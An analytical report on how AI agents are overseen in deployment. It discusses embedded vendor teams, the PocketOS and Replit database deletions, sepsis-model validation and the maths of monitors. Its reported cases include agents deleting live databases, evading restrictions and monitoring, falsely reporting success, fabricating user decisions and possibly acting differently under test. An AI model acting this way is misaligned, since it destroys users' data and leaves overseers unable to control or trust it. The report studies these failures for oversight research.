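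Tests built from the customer's cases show whether the other settings work together. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a method in which the tester specifies one workflow, a representative set of tasks, the software environment, and an oversight policy that defines when a person may step in. The test then profiles the agent's reliability, cost, and risks in that workflow, and how much human attention it needs. The worked example is a safety review for kidney injury after CT scans with contrast. Because the method tests the agent and its overseers together, an agent that needs constant supervision to be accurate will not appear cheap to run.

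Such tests can miss problems the team hasn't thought of, and they become outdated if the work changes and nobody updates them. A model upgrade can also make the configuration itself outdated, because instructions written for one model may not suit the next.

### How developers restrict agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) conducted the first systematic study of how developers build and restrict working agents, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they conducted 20 interview-based case studies and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom reported on agents in live or pilot use.

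Sixty-eight per cent of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurers' approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another can write bug reports about live systems but cannot change those systems. A third has the same access rights as the employee who uses it.

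People also do much of the checking. Pan and colleagues report that 74 per cent of the deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, although respondents could select several methods and 52 per cent also selected AI graders. In 15 of the 20 case studies, the team had no formal benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected results, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. One team's clients differed so much in their tools and dialogue that a standard benchmark was not feasible. An embedded team could build a benchmark from the customer's own cases, but this takes time. Two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling data.

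The survey percentages are based on few answers because every question was optional. The 68 per cent figure is based on 60 answers and the 74 per cent figure on 31. Even a random sample of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers also looked for successful deployments, so the study provides little evidence about agents that companies abandoned. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

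Since then, coding agents, at least, have begun to run for much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user to approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

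Other evidence from 2026 shows companies being more cautious. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), a study of twelve companies, eleven reported practices at level 1 or 2 on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale, and none reported anything above level 3. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of the tool calls made through its API. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude made these classifications from a partial view of each customer's system, but they suggest that people supervise agents least on tasks with the most steps that could go wrong. The longer an agent runs alone, the more its safety depends on permissions and limits set beforehand.

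### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. A single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, deleted the volume in nine seconds.

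Crane had put explicit safety rules in PocketOS's project configuration, in addition to Cursor's own, and concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact, but it shows a gap in the rules' wording. The rule the agent quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API.

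The credential is the setting a competent team would most likely have caught. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Either way, an engineer who had listed every token on the agent's machine, and what each could do, would have found the danger. Even if no narrower token existed, the engineer could have moved this one out of the agent's reach.

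The team would have had less control over Railway's 48-hour deletion delay, which applied when someone deleted a volume through the dashboard but not through the older interface that the agent used. Only Railway could change that, and it has since done so. But Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deleted its backups, so the team could have known to keep a backup elsewhere. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy before Railway recovered the rest of the data.

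Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive responded that the company had tests for this. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that agent and used the older interface directly. An on-site team could have tested that route, for instance by giving PocketOS's agent a broken credential in a disposable copy of the system and watching what it did next. Anthropic had given a reason to try this some weeks earlier, when it published its example of an agent searching for tokens.

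Crane's account mentions nobody whose job was to check what the agent could reach. The founder had created the token, and no engineers from Cursor or Railway appear in the story until after the deletion. Crane blames both companies and has contacted lawyers.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by instructing an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, because Replit's system had no way to enforce one, according to SaaStr.

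The most important setting was the database connection. The agent developed the app on the same database that held the live records, although SaaStr had assumed that development and live data were separate. A competent engineer would have asked where the agent's changes went before loading real records, and could then have kept those records out of the project or stored a copy elsewhere. Replit was better placed to provide a lasting fix, and announced one within days. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database and the published app to a separate live one. The agent may be no more likely to follow instructions than before, but it no longer has a direct connection to the live data.

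An engineer who knew the product would also have had good reason to doubt the agent after the deletion, when it told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes, and Lemkin did recover the data. The project had no such engineer, and SaaStr itself describes it as an attempt to build an app "without a developer".

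### Whether this is ordinary access management

For these two incidents, the objection that neither company needed an embedded team is largely right. Narrow credentials, separate databases and backups stored elsewhere are ordinary access management and system administration, and an engineer can set them up without knowing anything about car rental. Both vendors also improved their products for all their customers, which an engineer at one site could not have done. A company that fears losing its database should get these basics in place before paying engineers to study its workflows.

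The objection is weaker when an agent does harm with permissions it needs. The invoice agent has to be able to pay suppliers, so the wholesaler cannot forbid payments. To set a sensible limit, someone has to know how large a normal invoice is, which suppliers bill in parts, and how many queries a clerk can check properly in a day.

An agent with the same access rights as an employee can still use them in ways the employee wouldn't. A clerk may have the right to edit bank details but use it only twice a year, after telephoning the supplier. The agent would have the same right without the habit of telephoning first. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent can do and what its user intended. A standard list of access rights records only what the agent can do.

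This reply rests on reasoning about how limits work, since nobody has measured whether embedded teams set better ones. It also shows that whoever sets the limits needs to know the workflow, but that knowledge does not have to come from outside engineers. The wholesaler's clerks already know which suppliers bill in halves, though they are less likely to know that an agent whose login fails may look for another password. An embedded engineer could combine the two kinds of knowledge, but so could the wholesaler's own IT administrator, after spending a week with the clerks and reading a few published incident reports.

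## What implementation science found about local adaptation

Implementation science is the study of how tools and practices fare once people use them. Its researchers have long argued over whether a programme works best when staff deliver it as designed or when they adapt it to local conditions. An embedded team faces the same choice when deciding whether to change an agent's instructions or limits for one customer. The field's evidence comes from clinics, schools and community programmes, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

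### Fidelity and adaptation

Fidelity is the degree to which staff use a tool or practice as its designers intended. A local adaptation is a change that fits it to one site. In *Implementation Matters*, Durlak and DuPre (2008) reviewed evidence on 542 programmes for children and adolescents, including mentoring, anti-bullying and drug-prevention schemes. On average, programmes that staff carried out carefully had effects at least two to three times as large as those of programmes with serious delivery problems. Across 59 mentoring studies, for example, the average effect size (the difference between two groups, in standard deviations) was 0.18 for programmes that monitored delivery and 0.06 for those that reported no monitoring.

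These programmes probably differed in other ways, since an organisation that monitors its mentors may also choose them better. Durlak and DuPre add that good delivery could make programmes up to 12 times as effective. That figure is a statistical projection for 46 drug-prevention programmes whose measured average effect was close to zero.

Programmes often worked with fidelity of about 60 per cent. Few studies got above 80 per cent, and none achieved perfect fidelity. Only three of the 59 studies that Durlak and DuPre examined individually had measured adaptation, and all three found that local changes improved the results. Three studies are too few to settle whether adaptation helps, but most researchers had not looked for benefits because they treated adaptation as a failure of delivery.

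Durlak and DuPre conclude that staff should preserve a programme's core components, the parts that make it work, and may adapt the rest. But for most programmes, researchers don't know which components are core. One study of school anti-bullying schemes linked only two of six components to better results. In a large study of welfare-to-work programmes, close monitoring of clients was associated with worse results.

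For the invoice agent, human review of every large payment before the money leaves is a plausible core component, while the €5,000 limit and the wording of the request to the clerk are adaptable. The team could apply the limit to whole invoices instead of single payments and still preserve the rule's function. Raising the limit to €50,000 while the clerk is on holiday would barely change the rule's wording, but it would let payments of up to €50,000 leave without anyone seeing them. This division between core and adaptable parts is a guess, because nobody has run trials to find out which parts of an agent's configuration keep it safe.

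The review also gives a reason not to rely on a team's account of its own work. In the few studies that compared outside observers' ratings of delivery with staff's own reports, the observers' ratings tended to track results better. In one drug-prevention study, the observers' ratings were linked to all three outcomes, while the self-reports were linked to none.

### Keeping a record of each change

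Nobody can work out later which changes at a site helped unless someone records them. In *The FRAME*, Stirman, Baumann and Miller (2019) list eight things to record about each change. They call any change a modification and reserve "adaptation" for deliberate, planned ones. The table applies their scheme to two invented changes at the wholesaler.

| What FRAME records | The limit now covers whole invoices | An engineer switches off the clerk's approval |
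|---|---|---|
| When and how | Second month of live use, after a review of traces | Last day of the quarter, during a backlog |
| Planned or reactive | Planned, with a test beforehand | Reactive |
| Who decided | The engineer and the finance manager | The engineer alone |
| What changed | How the limit counts payments | Who has to agree to a payment |
| Level | Every invoice at this customer | Every invoice that week |
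| Type of change | Refinement of a rule | Removal of a rule |
| Fit with the original design | Consistent, as the clerk still sees large payments | Inconsistent, as nobody sees them |
| Reason | To stop split payments | To clear the backlog |

The entry on the original design depends on knowing which elements are core. Stirman and her co-authors provide the code "unknown" for cases where neither theory nor evidence shows this, and anyone keeping an honest record for an AI agent would use it often.

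People may also be generous when they rate their own changes. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* describes how researchers adapted a course for people who care for someone with dementia. They coded 32 modifications and rated them all consistent with the original. They may well have been right, but an engineer who has just switched off an approval would be tempted to rate that change the same way.

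A vendor could learn a lot from such records if engineers at many sites kept them in the same format. For example, if ten teams independently change how the payment limit works, the vendor's default is probably wrong.

### Changes that continue after launch

Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013), in *The dynamic sustainability framework*, go further in favour of adaptation. They reject the common assumptions that a programme will do less good in ordinary use than in trials ("voltage drop") and that results get worse as staff depart from the manual ("program drift"). In their view, nobody can perfect a programme before people use it, because the programme, the place and the wider system of laws and markets all keep changing. They recommend that staff keep measuring how well the three fit together and improving the programme, much as developers do with software such as Firefox.

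This is a proposal rather than a finding, and Chambers and his co-authors ask researchers to test its seven principles. The proposal suits AI agents better than a fixed manual does, since the model, the software around it and the customer's work can all change within months. It also counts against short engagements, because a team that configures an agent in 45 days and leaves has treated the configuration as finished. *An initial typology of approaches used by policy and practice agencies* describes an alternative from public health, in which an outside agency stays involved and keeps adjusting its support.

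Continual improvement is riskier when the aim is preventing rare harm. Suppose the clerk's approval stops one fraudulent payment a year and delays fifty legitimate ones a week. A team that removes it will see faster payments for months, and the change will look like an improvement in its data until the fraudulent invoice arrives. Chambers and his co-authors do accept compliance checks where people know the core components. For safety rules, a team would need to agree on those components before it started optimising.

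### Outsiders who work inside clinics

The closest parallel to an embedded team is practice facilitation, in which a trained helper works with a clinic to change how it operates. Helpers are often nurses with management experience, according to *A real-world stepped wedge cluster randomized trial of practice facilitation*. They find areas for improvement, set goals with the staff and supply tools to reach those goals.

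Baskerville and colleagues pooled 23 trials of facilitation in 2012, 20 of them randomised. *Achieving change in primary care* reports their effect size as 0.56 in favour of facilitation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.68), with some signs of publication bias. If clinics' results follow a bell curve, the average clinic with a facilitator would do better than about 71 per cent of clinics without one.

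Reviews often add that clinics with a facilitator were 2.76 times as likely to adopt guidelines. This appears to be the same result in another form, because the standard formula converts an effect size of 0.56 into an odds ratio of 2.76. An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 40 per cent of clinics without a facilitator adopt a guideline, an odds ratio of 2.76 implies that about 65 per cent of clinics with one will, which is 1.6 times as many.

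*Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* reports that helpers had larger effects when they tailored their work to the clinic, and also when they visited more often or for longer. This favours engineers who learn the customer's routines over those who install a standard package. But in all 23 trials, the helpers also measured each clinic's performance and showed the staff the results, so the trials can't separate the value of having a person there from the value of the feedback. An automated monitor could supply some of that feedback to a company.

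Other trials have been less encouraging. *The effectiveness of a semi-tailored facilitator-based intervention to optimise chronic care management* reports a Danish trial, larger than most in Baskerville's review, that found no effect on its main outcome and some effect on secondary ones. The Danish researchers took their outcomes from administrative registers, while the earlier trials had relied mainly on questionnaires and audits of patient records, which the interests of the people involved can influence more easily.

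*Improving chronic disease prevention and screening in primary care* describes the BETTER trial, which compared facilitation of the whole practice with training one of the practice's own staff to hold prevention visits with patients. Facilitation had an effect size of 0.36, which the researchers did not count as a benefit, while the trained staff member's visits had an effect size of 1.45. The facilitators did not see patients directly and had only seven months, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of using an insider rather than an outsider. Still, a customer could reasonably ask what it would gain by training a clerk before it pays for an engineer.

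Facilitation can also improve health itself. *Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* also describes a large trial in Vietnam in which trained lay workers helped community groups, and deaths among newborns fell significantly after three years. Most of the evidence, however, is about whether clinics adopted a practice that researchers already knew to be good. Facilitators in those trials had a guideline to work from, whereas an embedded team looking for misbehaviour that the laboratory missed does not. The trials therefore support the claim that outsiders can help a site configure and adapt a tool, but provide little evidence about whether they notice faults.

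### A sepsis model outside its vendor's tests

Evidence on faults comes from hospitals that use AI to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

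*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), despite raising alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

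Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had in effect learned to predict what doctors had already recognised. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later test that used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

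An engineer who watched the alerts would have struggled to discover most of this, because a missed case produces no alert. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases by checking every stay against a separate definition of sepsis. The equivalent at the wholesaler would be to compare bank statements with suppliers' invoices instead of reading only the traces that a monitor has flagged.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. However, catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its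 neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with a threshold chosen for the site, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop in the next 12 hours.

All four health systems had tuned the model, so the results don't show how much tuning helped. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per patient. It fell to 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians see them, and there were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

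Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a popular local adaptation, in which the hospital mutes a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms had muted later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they note that it cannot make alerts more accurate. A team that mutes a noisy monitor for an AI agent could also lose accuracy in exchange for fewer alerts without realising it.

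Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. A customer that already has the data to find a fault may still need someone whose job is to look for it.

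### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Duke University's health system instead built its own tool, Sepsis Watch. An earlier warning system at Duke had failed. For some high-risk patients its pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications.

The developers trained the new model on Duke's own patients and ran it silently for three months before launch. They also assigned a nurse to watch the scores on an iPad and telephone the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The doctor decides whether to treat. Only about 20 per cent of patients above the high-risk threshold turn out to have sepsis, so without the nurse the doctors would face many false alarms. Duke's clinicians had told the developers that most failures came from poor follow-up rather than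 poor detection, so the tool tracks whether each patient's treatment is complete.

Much of what made the planned telephone call work was not itself planned. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), because the tool had disturbed the normal relations between nurses and doctors and someone had to mend them. Most of this work fell to the nurses, who had to bring a risk score to doctors who ranked above them and sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient. The nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts, and learned to put each score in the context of the patient's condition.

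Sendak and colleagues include the people who built Sepsis Watch, and they based their account of its use on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Their account is good evidence of how staff came to accept the tool, but it doesn't measure how many of the model's errors staff caught. Staff may even have trusted the model too much at first, before they adjusted.

The case also gives only partial support to the vendors' version of embedding. The nurses were Duke's own employees, and they succeeded because they knew the doctors. The developers, also in-house, normally handed projects over after 12 months but kept responsibility for this one on the principle "we built it, we own it". A visiting engineer could copy the silent trial and the screening step, but would find it much harder to gain the standing the nurses had with their colleagues. Repair of this kind can also hide a tool's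 faults from the people who could fix them, as workarounds in hospitals often do.

### How far the comparison extends to agents

In the hospital cases, the same product performed differently from site to site, and local data exposed faults that the vendor's figures had not. This supports the argument for testing an AI agent on the customer's own cases, whoever does the testing.

A sepsis model, however, produces a number, and nothing happens to the patient until a person acts on it, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Duke's nurses could filter out false alarms before they did harm, but a clerk who reviews the invoice agent's payments the next morning may have to ask a supplier for the money back. To copy Duke's arrangement, the wholesaler would have to require approval for every payment, and people become less attentive when they have to approve things frequently.

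Agents also change faster. Epic's two versions were four years apart, so a hospital that validated the first could rely on the result for some time. The model an agent runs on may change within months, so the wholesaler's team would need automated tests to keep its results current.

Duke's silent trial worked because the model computes a score the same way whether or not anyone acts on it. An agent that recognises a trial may behave differently in it. Teachers and nurses may also behave differently when researchers observe them, but the researchers can usually assume that the programme under study does not react to being observed.

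Finally, fidelity makes sense only if there is a proven original to follow. Some of the youth programmes had worked in trials before other sites adopted them. The invoice agent's configuration exists only at the wholesaler and has no such record. The team can follow the vendor's safety advice faithfully, but nobody has shown in a trial that doing so prevents misbehaviour.

### A trial that could test embedded teams

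Researchers could measure what embedded teams add with a stepped-wedge trial, a design that they have already used for practice facilitation. Every site starts without the team and every site eventually gets it, but a lottery decides the order. Parchman, Noel and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized trial of practice facilitation*, used a simpler relative of this design, in which 40 small clinics got a facilitator either at once or after a delay. Twelve companies that use the same invoice agent might follow this schedule:

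| Sites | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No team | Team | Team | Team | Team |
| 4–6 | No team | No team | Team | Team | Team |
| 7–9 | No team | No team | No team | Team | Team |
| 10–12 | No team | No team | No team | No team | Team |

The lottery need not cost the vendor much, because engineers are in short supply and some customers may have to wait anyway.

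The analysis treats each site's result in each period as the sum of a site effect, a period effect, θ × T, and chance. T is 1 once the team has arrived and 0 before, so θ is the team's effect. Suppose staff at the first three sites catch 25 per cent of faults before the team arrives and 50 per cent afterwards, while the waiting sites go from 25 to 35 per cent over the same months because the vendor has improved its automated monitor. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the team's effect at 25 percentage points. Subtracting the 10-point rise at the waiting sites leaves 15. A model update that reaches every site at once also becomes part of the period effect, as long as it doesn't change how useful the team is.

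To measure the outcome at each site, researchers could plant known faults, such as invented records of split payments, in the material that staff review and record the share they catch. This would be better than counting the faults each site reports, because a good team would find more and make its site look worse. It would also be better than random audits, which would find too few faults. If 1 run in 2,000 goes wrong, 500 traces from each of twelve sites would contain about three cases in total. Planting faults tests the people and the monitor without requiring the agent to misbehave, but it cannot reveal whether they would notice a kind of fault that the researchers had not thought of.

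For a fair comparison, all twelve sites would also need the same automated monitor from the start. Otherwise, researchers would credit the engineers with what the software does. The result of the BETTER trial is a good reason to give some sites a trained employee of their own instead of the vendor's engineer. Some teams leave after 45 days, so researchers would have to keep measuring after the teams are gone.

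The benefit that embedded teams bring to other sites would still be hard to measure. If an engineer at the first site reports a fault and the vendor fixes it for every customer, the waiting sites improve too and the estimate of θ shrinks. A team that reported faults perfectly could then appear to have achieved nothing. To allow for this, the researchers would need a record of where each of the vendor's fixes came from, which engineers could supply by logging every change along the lines of FRAME.

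## What people on site notice and what they overlook

At the failure rate assumed earlier, the wholesaler's invoice agent misbehaves in about ten of its 20,000 runs a month. The embedded team can discover a bad run by reading its trace or checking its result against the company's records, or they can be alerted by a complaint or an automated monitor. Reading traces at random finds almost nothing when faults are this rare. People do much better when software narrows the search and when they know the business well enough to tell an unusual payment from a wrong one.

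### How faults come to light

| Route | What it reveals best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample of traces | Common faults, false claims about steps taken | Rare faults |
| Comparing outcomes with records | Wrong, missing or duplicate payments | Improper steps that led to a correct payment |
| Complaints | Harm to someone who notices it | Errors in the other party's favour |
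| Automated flags | Known patterns in any of the 20,000 runs | Patterns that nobody has described to the monitor |

If the agent skips the purchase-order lookup but pays the right amount, the bank statement will look correct, and only the trace will show the missing step.

Checking an agent's work against other records can expose an error that doesn't appear in the agent's own log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who had an agent order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Checking only the outcome is not enough either, because an agent can make a correct payment with a password it wasn't authorized to use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch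 agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they run.

Whether anyone complains about an agent's mistake depends on who loses by it. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid will telephone, but one that is paid twice may keep quiet. Complaints also come after the harm, though they can point directly to the error. In one of the coding sessions in Zhang's study for Transluce, an agent was supposed to ask its user a series of questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool failed and returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent recorded a dozen decisions that the user had never made. A careful reader could have found the empty answers in the trace, but the user only had to remember that nobody had asked any questions, and wrote to say so.

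An automated monitor can check every trace, but only for the kinds of fault it is configured to detect, and only in the records it receives. If the agent pays for a delivery that never arrived, the trace may contain nothing to flag.

### What takes knowledge of the business

Suppose a supplier bills the wholesaler €3,000, the wholesaler sends the goods back, and the supplier issues a credit note for the full amount. The agent matches the invoice to the purchase order, finds that the amounts agree, and pays. The wholesaler didn't mean to allow this payment, but every step in the trace looks orderly. To see the mistake, someone has to know that the goods went back, or know that credit notes exist and where the company keeps them.

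A clerk may know that the finance manager agreed by phone to withhold a disputed payment, or that a supplier has used the same bank for twenty years and would not announce a new account by email. The engineer is more likely to notice that the agent reported a lookup it never made.

Outsiders who have only the trace often can't judge what they find. The Transluce researchers could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered, because they did not have the rest of the code. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the rules that protected a shared copy of the code, and the user kept asking for more changes. A person on site could have asked whether the user found the shortcut convenient, as may have been the case.

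Lack of knowledge can also make a reviewer more trusting. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom deferred to agents in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". An engineer with no accounting experience may review the wholesaler's invoices in much the same way.

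### How many bad runs the readers would catch

If the team reads a random 2 per cent of the traces, it reads 400 a month. Assume that it recognises 70 per cent of the bad runs it reads. Its expected catch is then

B × f × s = 10 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.14 bad runs a month,

where B is the number of bad runs, f is the share of traces that the team reads, and s is its sensitivity, the share of bad runs it recognises on reading them. At this rate the team would catch one bad run about every seven months.

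Now add a monitor with a recall of 80 per cent, which means that it flags 80 per cent of the bad runs. It also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones by mistake. If N is the total number of runs, r the recall and a the false alarm rate, the number of flags is

r × B + a × (N − B) = 8 + 199.9, or about 208 a month.

If the team reads every flagged trace, it catches B × r × s = 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 bad runs a month. It reads about half as many traces as before and catches 40 times as many bad runs.

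| What the team reads each month | Traces read | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| A random 2 per cent | 400 | 0.14 |
| Every flag, with 1 per cent false alarms | 208 | 5.6 |
| As many flags as it has time for, with 5 per cent false alarms | 400 of about 1,007 | 2.2 |
| A random 2 per cent, if 1 run in 50 is bad | 400 | 5.6 |

The last row shows that random reading works well for common faults. Random reading is also the simplest way to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described to the monitor, if it happens often enough.

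The formula assumes that the sample is random, that a bad run is recognisable from its trace, and that the readers read every trace assigned to them. It also assumes that they recognise 70 per cent of bad runs whether or not the monitor has flagged them. But the monitor may flag the more obvious cases, which people would also find easier to recognise, or 200 false alarms a month may tire the readers.

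Even in the favourable case, the monitor misses two bad runs a month. If the team used the time it had saved to read 192 randomly chosen unflagged traces a month, it would catch one of them about every six years. It would need another source to find them, such as the bank statement or a phone call from a supplier.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has run such an arrangement among its own staff on a far larger scale. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, with access to the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. The monitor assigns a category and a severity to anything suspicious, and people then investigate.

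Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. Most of what the monitor found came from agents that went too far to finish a task. They disguised commands, called other copies of the model to get round restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent that was refused access tried several workarounds before it complied. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

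The comparison with OpenAI's employees bears most directly on embedded teams. According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that people might have missed. This is evidence against the idea that proximity to the agents is enough to reveal faults, but it isn't decisive. These employees were using the agents to get their own work done, whereas an embedded team has time set aside for looking. They may also have noticed things that they never reported. And the agents were writing code, where most of the relevant facts are in the trace, whereas a trace would not show whether a supplier's goods went back to the warehouse.

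OpenAI also acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in real use. Catching every case that employees reported is a fairly easy test if they report mainly the obvious ones.

Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. Out of 20 million runs, that could still be nearly 20,000, or about a month's work for the wholesaler's agent. Embedded teams build bespoke set-ups, so a customer's agent may well resemble the part that OpenAI had not covered. A team can avoid creating gaps in the monitor's coverage by making sure that every tool it connects also sends its records to the monitor.

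### What Transluce found in 8,600 coding sessions

The Transluce study better shows what ordinary users encounter, since its sessions came from a public collection as well as the organisation's own work. The researchers wrote detailed rules for identifying misrepresented success and evasion of monitoring, which included skipping a check without permission. An AI judge applied these rules to each transcript, and a second model then argued against each severe finding to filter out false accusations. After this step, the rate was about 2 per cent for each kind.

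OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of runs are a rate of at most 1 in 20,000. The gap between the two organisations' rates shows how much a reported fault rate depends on what the monitor counts. It does not mean that OpenAI's agents behaved hundreds of times better, because the organisations defined severity differently and studied different users. A customer that hears "no serious incidents" from its embedded team should ask which actions the team would have called serious.

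The agents often justified skipping a check by saying that the change was small or that the failing tests were unrelated to it, but they seldom verified this. Almost half of the severe cases of evasion came from one user, possibly because this user's projects had explicit rules for code review, while many other sessions had no review process to evade. Likewise, if a team at the wholesaler writes down who must approve what, the monitor can test the agent against those rules, and recorded violations may rise even though the agent behaves no worse.

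Omissions were harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to read the whole transcript to confirm that the agent had never done something. The researchers decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Someone who knows the job may spot omissions more easily. For example, a clerk who expects a weekly list of unmatched invoices will notice when it stops arriving.

### Why people miss rare faults

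People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rarely there. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

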